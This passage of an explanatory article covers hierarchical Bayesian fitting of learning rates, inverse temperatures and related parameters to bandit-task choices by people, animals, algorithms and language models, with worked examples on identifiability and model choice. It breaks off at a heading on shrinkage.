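# Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of learning rates, inverse temperatures and other decision parameters in people, animals, algorithms and language models

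## Learning rates, inverse temperatures and the choices they are estimated from

In studies of decision-making, researchers use hierarchical Bayesian estimation to fit a small mathematical model of how agents learn and choose to many agents' records of choices and rewards. This gives a few parameters for each agent and a few more for the group. An agent can be a person, a laboratory animal, a learning algorithm, or one run of a language model through a task. Two parameters appear in almost every study. The learning rate (α) is the fraction of the gap between expected and received reward that the agent closes when it updates its expectation. The inverse temperature (β) is how strongly differences in expected reward influence the agent's choices. Researchers can't observe either parameter directly, so they infer both from the agent's choices.

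### The bandit task

Most of the data come from bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the general form, which has K options and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one option and receives a reward drawn at random from that option's payoff distribution, which the agent does not know. In the standard version the agent learns nothing about the options it did not pick, so it must divide its rounds between the option that has given the best rewards so far and others that might be better.

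Experimenters vary the details. Zhang and colleagues used two versions. One has 20 games of ten rounds between two options, and the other has a single game of 300 rounds between four options whose average payoffs drift over time. Other experimenters reshuffle the payoffs partway through, or attach a picture or a sound to each option. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists applications to animals and people in neuroscience, psychology and medicine.

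For a two-option task, the free R package hBayesDM needs a table with three columns, according to its manual by Ahn, Haines and Zhang, *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling of Decision-Making Tasks*. The columns record who chose, which option they chose (1 or 2), and the outcome (1 for a reward, −1 for a loss). Everything the method can estimate about an agent comes from a table like this and the researcher's model.

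### From rewards to choices

The basic model has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. The learning rule is the delta rule, which Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972. The agent keeps an expected value Q for each option, and after choosing an option and receiving reward r it updates that option's value:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the prediction error. If α is 0 the agent never learns, and if α is 1 Q equals the latest reward. In between, Q is a weighted sum of the rewards the option has given, with weight α on the most recent, α(1 − α) on the one before it, α(1 − α)² on the one before that, and so on. A higher learning rate therefore means a shorter memory for rewards. For α = 0.3 the weights run 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, and a reward from several choices ago still counts. For α = 0.9 they run 0.90, 0.09, 0.009, and Q depends almost entirely on the last reward.

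The choice rule is the softmax. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βQ), so that for option i

P(i) = exp(βQ_i) / Σ_j exp(βQ_j)

With two options, A and B, the choice depends only on the difference between their values, and the formula simplifies to P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, regardless of what it has learned. If A's value is 0.3 higher than B's, the agent picks A about 71% of the time with β = 3 and more than 99% of the time with β = 20. Because the agent sometimes picks the option it values less, the model allows for both exploration and mistakes, but it does not distinguish between them.

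### The likelihood of three choices

The two rules together assign a probability to every choice in a record. For example, an agent with α = 0.3 and β = 3, whose two values both start at 0, chooses A and wins 1, chooses A again and wins nothing, then chooses B.

| Round | Q_A before | Q_B before | Choice | Probability of that choice | Natural log | Reward | Q_A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
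| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | A | 0.71 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | B | 0.35 | −1.06 | not needed | 0.21 |

The product of the three probabilities, about 0.12, is the likelihood of the sequence, which is the probability that an agent with these parameters would make exactly these choices, given the rewards it received. Researchers work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the sum of the logs in the table, about −2.09. As Wilson and Collins (2019) point out in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a computer may round the product of hundreds of numbers below 1 down to zero, but it can easily represent the sum of their logs.

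With the choices held fixed, doubling β to 6 makes the second choice more probable (0.86), because A then had the higher value, but it makes the switch to B much less probable (0.22), and the log likelihood drops to −2.36. Raising α to 0.9 with β back at 3 makes both choices more probable. The first win raises Q_A to 0.9, which makes the repeat very probable, and the loss that follows lowers it to 0.09, which makes the switch unsurprising. The log likelihood rises to −1.60.

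The maximum-likelihood fit to these three choices is α = 1 with β arbitrarily large, which describes an agent that remembers only the last reward and always acts on it. Its log likelihood is −1.39. An agent that ignores rewards and chooses at random (β = 0) has a log likelihood of −2.08, slightly better than the sensible-looking values the example began with. Three choices provide little information about the parameters, and the likelihood alone does not penalize extreme values that happen to fit them.

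Longer records help, but the effect of each parameter still depends on the other. Wilson and Collins simulated agents over 1,000 rounds with two options that paid off 20% and 80% of the time. In the first ten rounds, the learning rate that gave the most correct choices was lower when β was higher. In the last ten rounds, when there was nothing left to learn, agents with both a high learning rate and a high β did worse because any unlucky result from the better option could make them switch to the other one. A researcher therefore cannot tell from poor performance late in a task which parameter is responsible, and some pairs of α and β imply almost the same choices.

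The search for the best-fitting pair can miss it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitting problem is not convex for their version of the model, in which the values of unchosen options also fade. An algorithm that increases the likelihood step by step may therefore stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. The usual remedy, which Wilson and Collins recommend, is to start the search from many random points and keep the best result.

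### Prior and posterior

Bayesian estimation assigns a plausibility to every possible pair of parameter values instead of finding a single best pair. The prior is the distribution of plausibility over these pairs before the researcher sees an agent's choices. The likelihood is the probability of those choices under each pair. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, which is the plausibility of each pair given the choices.

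If β is fixed at 3 and α can only be 0.3 or 0.9, the likelihoods of the three choices above are 0.124 and 0.203. A researcher who considers both values equally plausible beforehand gets a posterior of 38% for α = 0.3 and 62% for α = 0.9. Suppose instead that four out of five agents in earlier work had learned slowly, so that the prior is 80% for α = 0.3 and 20% for α = 0.9. The same three choices then give a posterior of 71% for α = 0.3. The choices raise the probability of α = 0.9 in both cases, but three choices are weak evidence. With three hundred, the prior would matter far less.

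In practice α can take any value between 0 and 1, so the posterior is a curve. The course chapter *From simulation to model fitting* gives a simpler example with one parameter, the rate at which an agent picks its right hand. The simulated agent has a true rate of 0.8 and makes 120 choices, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible under the prior. The posterior centres on 0.83, with 90% of its mass between about 0.77 and 0.88. The width of this range, called a credible interval, shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a point estimate of 0.83 alone would not show.

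### One agent at a time, all at once, or as members of a group

Most studies include more than one agent, such as thirty patients or two hundred runs of a language model, so the researcher has to decide how much each agent's data should influence the estimates for the others.

One option is to fit each agent separately. This preserves the differences between agents, but each estimate depends on one short record, and Ahn, Haines and Zhang (2017), in *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, describe the results as often noisy and unreliable. The estimate of α = 1 from three choices is an extreme example. Researchers can make separate fits more stable by using a fixed prior. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, did this for a language model playing slot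 machines, fitting each run of 96 choices separately with priors from an earlier study.

The other extreme is to pool all the choices and estimate one α and one β for everybody. These estimates are stable because they draw on plenty of data, but they may not describe any individual. If half of a group learns fast and the other half slowly, the pooled learning rate will probably fall between the two, and the pooled estimates can't be used to tell who differs from whom.

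Hierarchical estimation assumes that each agent's α and β come from a group distribution, and it estimates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of that distribution together with the agents' own parameters from the same data. The group distribution serves as the prior, like the one in the example above, where four out of five earlier agents had been slow learners, but the researcher no longer has to guess the proportion. It pulls the estimates for agents with little data more strongly toward the group mean, an effect called shrinkage.

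The third approach became common mainly because experiments in psychology and neuroscience often yield too few choices to estimate one individual's parameters precisely. People get tired, animals stop when they have had enough, and a patient may manage only one session. Ahn and colleagues simulated thirty players of the Iowa gambling task, a card game with two profitable decks and two losing ones. Hierarchical estimates of the players' loss aversion (the extra weight of a loss relative to an equal gain) recovered the true values better than separate maximum-likelihood fits did. The simulated players followed the model that both methods assumed, but real players will follow it only approximately. Predictions can be tested without knowing the true parameters. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Reinforcement Learning*, van Geen and Gerraty (2020) found that hierarchical models predicted choices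 outside the fitted data better than the alternatives they tried, and needed less data to do it.

Hierarchical estimation has a second advantage, which matters more for studies that compare groups. It gives posterior distributions for each group's mean and spread, so a researcher can estimate how far apart two groups are without first reducing each agent to a point estimate and ignoring its uncertainty.

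### Origins and uses

Fitting such models choice by choice spread through neuroscience in the 2000s. Daw (2011) reviewed the practice in *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models*, a tutorial chapter that fits simple models to simulated data and warns how they can mislead. Computational psychiatry, which tries to describe mental illness in terms of measurable processes such as learning from reward, adopted the same tools, but many clinical researchers found them too technical. Ahn and colleagues wrote hBayesDM for them in 2017. It fits a hierarchical model with one line of code, and the 2017 version already covered seven kinds of task, from slot machines to bargaining games. Its developers still maintain it, and version 2.0.1 has a build from October 2026. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested OpenAI's model on classic psychology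 experiments, including a two-option bandit. By 2024 researchers were fitting the delta rule and softmax to language models' choices. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, estimates the learning rate as the α that maximises the likelihood, with no group level. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) added a group level in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, treating each of the 200 runs per condition as a member of a group.

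Researchers mostly use the method to study differences in these parameters. Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, give two typical questions, whether patients with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder learn at a lower rate than the general population and whether a drug such as Ritalin changes the parameters. Other questions concern brain lesions, or why one healthy person learns faster than another. Sometimes researchers estimate α only to calculate the model's prediction error for every round, and neuroscientists then look for brain signals that rise and fall with that error.

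Language models are often compared with people. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same choice models to human participants, commercial language models and standard bandit algorithms, partly to find out whether a language model could stand in for a human participant in an experiment.

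## Choosing a model whose parameters the data can tell apart

Quite different pairs of α and β fitted the three choices in the earlier example almost equally well, and more choices would have narrowed the range. In some models, though, two sets of parameter values give exactly the same probability to every choice the agent could make, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Speekenbrink (2019), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models*, calls a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine the true values of its parameters. Researchers can often check this with a few lines of algebra before collecting any data.

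### Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature

The best-known case comes from attempts to measure how much a reward matters to an agent. Someone who cares little about winning should respond less to a win, so researchers add a reward sensitivity, ρ, which scales the reward before the agent learns from it:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Suppose all values start at 0. The first reward then moves Q to αρr, which is ρ times the value the basic model would give. Every later update keeps that proportion, because the old value and the new reward are both multiplied by ρ. The softmax therefore contains βρq, where q is the value without scaling, so only the product βρ affects choice. Agents with β = 6 and ρ = 1, β = 3 and ρ = 2, or β = 0.6 and ρ = 10 make every choice with the same probability if they share the same α. With α = 0.3, all three have a log likelihood of −2.36 for the three choices in the earlier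 table, and their likelihoods would stay equal however many choices were added.

A Bayesian fit returns separate posteriors for β and ρ, but the likelihood is the same for all values of β and ρ that have the same product. The prior alone therefore determines how that product is divided between them.

Most researchers therefore estimate only one of the two, and they give it different names. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, a study of cocaine users, call β "reinforcement sensitivity". *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* calls the same parameter "value sensitivity". *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fitted two families of models to one task, one with β and the other with ρ. If values start at 0 and nothing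 else in the model sets a scale, the simplest models in two such families are equivalent.

Another approach is to fix β at a plausible value. *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder* first estimated β in a model without ρ, then held it at the group mean while estimating ρ. This makes ρ estimable, but every difference in how randomly people chose then appears as a difference in ρ. If patients in such a study have a lower ρ, they may care less about the outcome or they may choose less consistently.

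### What breaks the tie, and how far

β and ρ come apart only if the value contains some quantity of known size that ρ does not multiply. A fixed starting value is one. If each option starts at Q₀ = 0.5 and the agent has chosen it n times, its value is ρq + (1 − α)ⁿQ₀, so the softmax contains βρq + β(1 − α)ⁿQ₀. The second term depends on β but not on ρ. It fades quickly, though. With α = 0.3 the factor (1 − α)ⁿ is 0.7 after one choice and 0.03 after ten, so it helps only while the agent has tried some option just a few times. The researcher also has to know the starting value. If the model estimates Q₀ too, the tie returns, because halving β while doubling ρ and Q₀ leaves every choice probability unchanged.

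The starting value can matter even in models without ρ. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* started values at 0.5 for pairs of options that could only win and at −0.5 for pairs that could only lose. Where people faced both kinds of pair, this fitted their choices better than starting all values at 0.

If gains and losses have separate sensitivities, the choices determine two products, βρ_gain and βρ_loss, and so the ratio of the two sensitivities, which shows whether losses weigh more than gains. The choices still do not determine β. Most of the four-option bandit models in the hBayesDM manual by Ahn and colleagues therefore have a reward sensitivity and a punishment sensitivity but no inverse temperature.

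A lapse term does not separate β from ρ either, since both still enter as a product, but it offers a different way to measure noise. It is the probability ξ that the agent picks at random among the K options, whatever their values:

P(i) = (1 − ξ) · softmax(i) + ξ/K

With two options and ξ = 0.1, an agent picks the worse option at least 5% of the time, even when the other is far better. An agent with a low βρ and no lapses makes fewer errors as the gap between the options widens. Data with both wide and narrow gaps can therefore separate ρ from ξ, which makes the estimate of ρ less affected by careless button presses.

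### Sensitivity to reward against speed of learning

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) left β out of their model in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*. They wanted to know whether anhedonia, the loss of pleasure common in depression, makes a reward count for less or makes people slower to learn from it. In their model, the first would mean a lower ρ and the second a lower α. If a response is rewarded 75% of the time, its value rises towards 0.75ρ at a speed set by α.

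In practice, ρ and α are hard to tell apart. In the task Huys and colleagues studied, participants saw a cartoon face with a long or a short mouth for a tenth of a second and reported which it was. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so people came to favour the better-paid answer when unsure. In simulations of the task, lowering either ρ or α weakened this preference. Huys and colleagues pooled 392 sessions from six experiments to get enough data, but their estimates of the two parameters still had a correlation of −0.41, at least partly because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other.

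Higher scores for anhedonic depression were associated with a lower ρ but not with α. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, mainly lowered α. The evidence for differences between groups was weaker. Models in which two groups differed in ρ or α had at most three times the support of a model with no difference.

The model has no β, so its ρ stands for the product βρ, and people who chose more randomly would also get a low ρ. Huys and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding a weight for following the instructions. That weight had a correlation of 0.93 with people's overall accuracy, so it absorbed much of the general noise in their choices.

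Later studies have not settled the question. Among depressed participants, *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that greater anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate and a higher outcome sensitivity, the reverse of the earlier pattern. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found no impairment. Different samples could explain the disagreement, and so could a trade-off between learning rate and outcome sensitivity that the models resolved differently.

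### Reward units

The same algebra makes β depend on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 100 divides every Q by 100, so an agent that makes the same choices needs a β 100 times as large. For example, β = 5 with rewards between 0 and 1 is equivalent to β = 0.05 with rewards between 0 and 100. Zhang and colleagues estimated a mean β of 0.168 for people in their four-option task, where payoffs centre on 50 points. Even though this β is small, the odds of choosing an option over one valued 10 points lower are exp(1.68), or more than 5 to 1. If they had recorded the same payoffs in hundreds of points, the estimate would have been 16.8.

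β also depends on how a researcher codes wins and losses. Recording a loss as −1 instead of 0 doubles the distance between a win and a loss, so β halves, and two papers can report different βs for identical behaviour. This coding also changes what a starting value of 0 means, because 0 on the scale from −1 to 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Sensitivities also have units. The hBayesDM manual gives gains of 50 and 100 as example entries for its four-option bandit. Entering the same payments in a currency unit worth a hundredth as much would make these numbers a hundred times larger and the estimated ρ a hundred times smaller. Some researchers rescale payoffs before fitting. For a card game with large losses, *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* divided every payoff by a fixed number, chosen so that the median participant's highest gain in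 the first ten trials became 1 and the largest loss −11.5. Readers need to know this divisor to compare β across studies.

### Learning rate against inverse temperature

α and β are identifiable in the basic model, but a short or badly designed task may not separate them. Speekenbrink calls this practical non-identifiability, where a particular data set is too small or too uninformative to pin the parameters down. Take one agent with α = 0.1 and β = 5 and another with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Both start at 0, and one option pays 1 every time the agent chooses it.

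| Rewards received so far | Chance of repeating, α = 0.1 and β = 5 | Chance of repeating, α = 0.5 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 10, then one miss | 0.95 | 0.62 |

After one reward, the softmax depends on α and β only through their product αβ, which is 0.5 for both agents. After many rewards, Q is close to 1 and the softmax depends almost entirely on β. Early choices therefore mostly constrain αβ, and late choices mostly constrain β. The gap in the second row is so small that a researcher would need about 700 choices made at that point to reach average odds of 20 to 1 for the right pair, compared with about 16 in the fourth row. Many games of two or three rounds can thus yield thousands of choices but provide little information about α and β separately.

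Reversals help because they make the agent learn again. If the option stops giving rewards after ten rewarded tries, the agent with α = 0.1 needs 20 unrewarded tries before its probability of choosing it falls below 60%, while the agent with α = 0.5 needs two. In a task without reversals, only the agent's reactions to runs of luck reveal anything about α in the late rounds.

The gap between payoffs should suit the agents' inverse temperature, β. Once an agent has learned that one option is worth 0.6 more than another, it picks the better one 99.75% of the time with β = 10 and virtually always with β = 20, and a hundred choices will rarely tell these apart. With a gap of 0.1, the rates are 73% and 88%, which are easier to tell apart. Agents with a low β need wide gaps, because narrow ones leave them choosing almost at random, and random choices carry no information about the learning rate.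 *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports simulations in which learning rates could be recovered well except when β was very low.

If parameters still trade off after the design is fixed, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* suggests rewriting the model with different parameters, or else reporting the trade-off so that readers do not mistake a correlation between fitted parameters for a fact about people. For short games, the product αβ is a natural parameter to estimate because the choices determine it best.

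### Perseveration, biased learning and forgetting

Real agents behave in ways that the delta rule and the softmax leave out. Researchers add a parameter for each of these behaviors, and they need data that can distinguish each new parameter from those already in the model.

Many agents tend to repeat their last choice whatever it paid. Perseveration, κ, adds a constant to the option chosen last:

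P(i) ∝ exp(βQ_i + κC_i), where C_i is 1 if the agent chose option i in the previous round and 0 otherwise

With κ = 0.9, the odds of repeating a choice are about 2.5 times what they would be from the values alone, and a negative κ describes an agent that tends to switch. Repeats after a miss are especially informative about κ, because both learning and perseveration predict repeats after a win. Leaving κ out can make a habit of repeating look like biased learning. Lim and colleagues fitted seven models to 70 cocaine users and 55 other volunteers, and the best had one learning rate, β and κ. It narrowly outperformed a model that added a separate learning rate for unrewarded trials.

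Wilson and Collins use a more gradual version, the choice kernel, which applies the delta rule to the agent's own choices. Each option has a score that moves towards 1 when the agent picks it and towards 0 otherwise. If the kernel's learning rate is 1, only the last choice counts and the kernel becomes κ.

An agent may also learn more from good news than from bad. The usual way to capture this is to give the delta rule two learning rates:

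Q ← Q + α⁺(r − Q) if r is above Q, and Q ← Q + α⁻(r − Q) if r is below Q

This changes where values settle as well as how quickly. For an option that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, gains and losses in value balance at

Q = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

If an agent learns equally fast from positive and negative prediction errors, its value for an option that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise settles around p. With a learning rate of α⁺ = 0.3 for positive errors and α⁻ = 0.1 for negative ones, the value of an option that pays half the time settles around 0.75, so the agent overrates it. The values of options that pay 80% and 20% of the time settle around 0.92 and 0.43, a gap of 0.49 instead of 0.60. A fit with a single learning rate may account for the smaller gap by estimating a lower inverse temperature β.

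The basic model also assumes that an agent remembers an option's value perfectly while choosing others. Forgetting lets that value fade:

Q_unchosen ← γ · Q_unchosen

γ ranges from 0, where the agent forgets immediately, to 1, where it forgets nothing. If all payoffs are positive, forgetting makes an abandoned option look worse over time, so the agent tends to repeat its current choice and forgetting resembles perseveration. If an option has mostly produced losses, forgetting makes it look better over time. A task with both gains and losses can therefore separate γ from κ more easily than one with only gains.

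### Learning from uncertainty

With a constant α, the tenth reward from an option moves its value by the same fraction as the first. The Kalman filter, a method engineers developed for tracking moving quantities from noisy measurements, lets the fraction depend on how uncertain the agent is. The agent keeps an estimate Q for each option and a standard deviation S that measures its uncertainty about Q. When it receives a reward, it updates both:

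k = S² / (S² + σ_o²), Q ← Q + k(r − Q), S² ← (1 − k)S²

Here σ_o² is the variance of the reward noise, and k takes the place of the learning rate. In the two-option task of Zhang and colleagues, S starts at 10 and σ_o² is 10, so k is 0.91 for the first reward from an option, then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the next three. Q is therefore close to the average of the rewards from that option so far.

If payoffs drift, S² also grows between rounds for every option by σ_d², which is larger when the drift is faster. With the values Zhang and colleagues use for their four-option task, k settles at about 0.55 for an option the agent picks every round and rises to about 0.95 for one it has not picked for a hundred rounds. The agent therefore learns faster about options it has not picked recently, which a constant α cannot reproduce.

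Speekenbrink proved that multiplying this model's starting variance, reward noise and drift by the same factor leaves every k unchanged. With an ordinary softmax, choices therefore depend only on the ratios of the variances, and the researcher has to fix one variance at an arbitrary value. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best, avoids this problem because choices also depend on the size of the variances.

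Many researchers fix more than one parameter. *Beyond reward learning deficits*, a study of early psychosis, set the reward noise and the drift in advance, and Zhang and colleagues set all the variances, using the task's true values for noise and drift. This makes the remaining parameters easier to estimate, but it assumes that every agent knows how noisy and changeable the payoffs are. An agent with mistaken beliefs about the task would appear to have an unusual β or φ.

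### An uncertainty bonus that is a ratio

Because the Kalman filter tracks uncertainty, researchers can ask whether agents seek it out. They add a bonus φ per unit of uncertainty to each option's value:

P(i) ∝ exp(β(Q_i + φS_i))

A positive φ means the agent tries options it knows little about, which researchers call directed exploration. A low β produces random exploration. Speekenbrink's result applies here too, since multiplying all the variances by c and dividing φ by √c leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

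Putting φ inside the bracket also makes it hard to estimate for an agent that hardly responds to reward. The exponent is βQ + βφS, so the choices determine the weight on value, β, and the weight on uncertainty, βφ. The bonus φ is the weight on uncertainty divided by the weight on value, which is how many points of expected reward the agent would give up for one more point of uncertainty. When β is near 0, this ratio can take almost any value.

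For example, Zhang and colleagues fitted this model, with a perseveration term, to ε-greedy, an algorithm that picks the option with the best average so far but with probability ε picks at random. The algorithm never seeks out uncertainty. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate of β fell from 0.111 to 0.012, and φ rose from −4.5 to 27. The weight on uncertainty, βφ, only went from about −0.50 to 0.32. Even 0.32 hardly affects choice in this task, because S is below 1 for an option the agent has tried ten times, and the difference in S between two options is smaller still. Someone reading φ alone would wrongly conclude that an almost random algorithm sought uncertainty the most.

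The ratio can also reverse a ranking. In the four-option task, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, when asked to think out loud, had a φ of −10.5 and a β of 0.044. DeepSeek-V3, asked only for its choice, had a φ of −4.4 and a β of 0.137. GPT-4o-mini avoided uncertain options more than twice as strongly as DeepSeek-V3 when measured by φ, but less strongly when measured by βφ, which is about −0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.61 for DeepSeek-V3.

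Researchers can avoid this by giving uncertainty its own weight outside the bracket. Zhang and colleagues do so in a second model for the two-option task. The model replaces the softmax with a normal distribution and gives separate weights to the difference in value and the difference in uncertainty. Perseveration raises the same issue. Zhang and colleagues' κ for people in the four-option task is 5.45 because it sits inside the bracket and is measured in points. Multiplying it by β = 0.168 gives about 0.92, which readers can compare with a κ from the formula Lim and colleagues use.

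### Delta rule and decay rule

Under the delta rule, an option's value approaches the average reward it has given. The decay rule, which researchers often use for the Iowa gambling task, builds up a running total instead. Every round, the expectation E of each option shrinks by a factor A, and the chosen option gains the utility u of its outcome:

E ← A·E + u for the chosen option, and E ← A·E for the others

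A is the share of the old expectation that the agent keeps, although papers often call it a learning rate. This name can mislead readers, because a high A means a long memory for rewards, while a high α means a short one. Researchers have also fitted the decay rule to language models, so the same confusion can affect comparisons with people.

If the values of unchosen options are multiplied by γ = 1 − α each round, the delta rule becomes the decay rule with A = 1 − α, except that all its values are α times as large. The decay rule therefore needs a β equal to α times the delta rule's β to predict the same choices. Under the decay rule, the value of an option that pays 1 every round approaches 10 with A = 0.9 but only 2 with A = 0.5, so changing A also changes the size of the values that β multiplies.

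The delta and decay rules make different predictions when an agent meets some options more often than others. In *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning*, Worthy, Otto and colleagues had people choose between A and B, which paid off 65% and 35% of the time, and in other rounds between C and D, which paid off 75% and 25% of the time. There were twice as many AB rounds as CD rounds. Someone who always picked the better option in 100 AB rounds and 50 CD rounds would win about 65 times with A and 37 or 38 times with C. In a later choice between A and C, the delta rule favours C for its better average and the decay rule favours A for its larger total. In *Learning reward frequency over reward probability*, Don, Otto and colleagues (2019) found that most people preferred A, and that models that learn totals fitted best overall.

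A standard bandit task would hardly have revealed this, because the better option has the higher average reward and, since people choose it more often, the higher total as well. Under the decay rule, an option can also have a high expectation simply because the agent has chosen it often.

### Choosing a starting set of models

The candidates should cover the explanations a researcher wants to test and those that could imitate them. Wilson and Collins start with five models for a two-option bandit:

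- random choice with a fixed preference for one option;
- repeating after a win and switching after a loss, with some noise;
- the delta rule with softmax;
- the choice kernel alone;
- the delta rule and the choice kernel together.

The first identifies agents that ignored the task, and the fourth identifies those that only repeat their own choices. Wilson and Collins also advise putting as much effort into fitting the rival models as the favoured one.

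For tasks with drifting payoffs, the set of candidate models is usually larger. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* combined two learning rules, the delta rule and a Kalman filter, with four choice rules, from a plain softmax to one with bonuses for uncertainty and perseveration. Comparing all eight combinations shows whether an advantage comes from the learning rule or the choice rule. The Kalman filter consistently beat the delta rule. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* fitted only Kalman-filter models to artificial neural networks, so it could compare choice rules but not learning rules.

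A set of parameters that suits one task may be wrong for another, even with the same agents. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* found that common bandit tasks bring out different ways of updating beliefs. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Task | Models to start with | What to fix or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, constant payoffs, short games | The five models above | Forgetting and separate learning rates, unless there are many games |
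| Payoffs that reverse | Delta rule with one or two learning rates, each with and without κ; forgetting | Either β or ρ |
| Several options with drifting payoffs | Delta rule and Kalman filter, each with and without κ; the filter also with an uncertainty bonus | At least one variance in the Kalman filter |
| Gains and losses of different sizes | Delta rule and decay rule, each with a separate weight for losses | Either β or the sensitivity to gains |
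| Some options on offer more often than others | Delta rule and decay rule | Nothing extra, if the task tests pairs that agents have not seen together |

Before fitting, a researcher can check whether a particular record will separate the terms in the choice rule. Zhang and colleagues state the condition for models like theirs. The researcher makes a table with a row for each round and columns for how the options differ in value, in uncertainty and in whether the agent chose them last. If one column is a weighted sum of the others across the whole record, no estimation method can separate their weights. The weights are also hard to separate when this is nearly true. For example, if an agent finds the better of two options at once and never leaves it, the repetition column is constant after the first round and the value column soon settles near a constant, so the researcher can hardly tell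 a large β from a large κ.

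## Setting up the group level

After choosing a model for one agent, the researcher chooses a distribution from which all the agents' learning rates and inverse temperatures come, and priors for its mean and spread. These choices determine how far each agent's estimates move towards those of the others. In a study with ten agents, a different prior can change an estimate severalfold.

### The model written out

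Ahn and colleagues describe the specification behind hBayesDM. For a two-option bandit with the delta rule and softmax it has three levels, where ~ means "comes from the distribution":

- **Group:** μ_a ~ Normal(0, 1) and σ_a ~ half-Cauchy(0, 5), and the same for μ_b and σ_b
- **Agent i:** a_i ~ Normal(μ_a, σ_a) and b_i ~ Normal(μ_b, σ_b), with α_i = Φ(a_i) and β_i = U · Φ(b_i)
- **Choice:** P(option k) = exp(β_i Q_k) / Σ_j exp(β_i Q_j), where the delta rule with learning rate α_i produces the Q values

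The numbers a_i and b_i are unbounded versions of α and β. The function Φ converts them back. It gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, so Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−2) = 0.02. U is the upper limit on β. The half-Cauchy is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, so it allows an occasional very large σ.

With thirty agents the model has 64 unknowns: an α and a β for each agent, two group means and two group standard deviations. The method estimates all of them together:

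P(all parameters | choices) ∝ P(choices | α, β) · P(a, b | μ, σ) · P(μ, σ)

The group mean and standard deviation do not appear in the first factor, so the choices provide information about them only through the agents' own parameters. Programmers often write a_i as μ_a + σ_a · z_i, where z_i is drawn from a standard normal distribution. This is the same model in a form that is easier to sample.

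This specification draws a_i and b_i independently, but real estimates may be correlated. Lim and colleagues found that α and β were correlated across the people in their study of cocaine users, which could reflect a real relationship or the trade-off between the two parameters. A researcher can add a correlation to the group level, but must then estimate another parameter.

### An unbounded scale for α and β

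The learning rate α must lie between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution has no limits. If the learning rates in a group average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a normal distribution for α itself puts a quarter of the agents below 0. Cutting the distribution off at 0 and 1 would keep α in range, but Ahn and colleagues avoid this because hard limits can keep the sampling algorithm from converging.

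Φ is the inverse of the probit function, and many researchers use the logit instead, with α = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The two curves have nearly the same shape but different scales. A learning rate of 0.84 corresponds to 1.0 on the probit scale and 1.67 on the logit scale, so the same σ describes a smaller spread of learning rates on the logit scale. Ahn and colleagues use the exponential function for parameters that only have to be positive, such as ρ.

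The conversion changes what the group mean refers to. Φ preserves the order of the agents, so if half of them have an a below μ, half have an α below Φ(μ). Φ(μ) is therefore the median learning rate. The mean is

mean α = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the median learning rate α is 0.84 and the mean is 0.76. The mean is lower because α cannot exceed 1, so its values spread further below the median than above it. An agent one standard deviation above μ has a learning rate of 0.98, and an agent one standard deviation below has 0.50.

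Two groups can have the same median and different means. If μ is 1 in both, but σ is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other, the median is 0.84 in both groups and the means are 0.81 and 0.71. The gap between median and mean can be larger for a parameter on the exponential scale, where μ = 1 and σ = 1 give a median of 2.7 and a mean of 4.5. Readers who compare group values across papers need to know which of the two each paper reports.

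### Shrinkage in numbers

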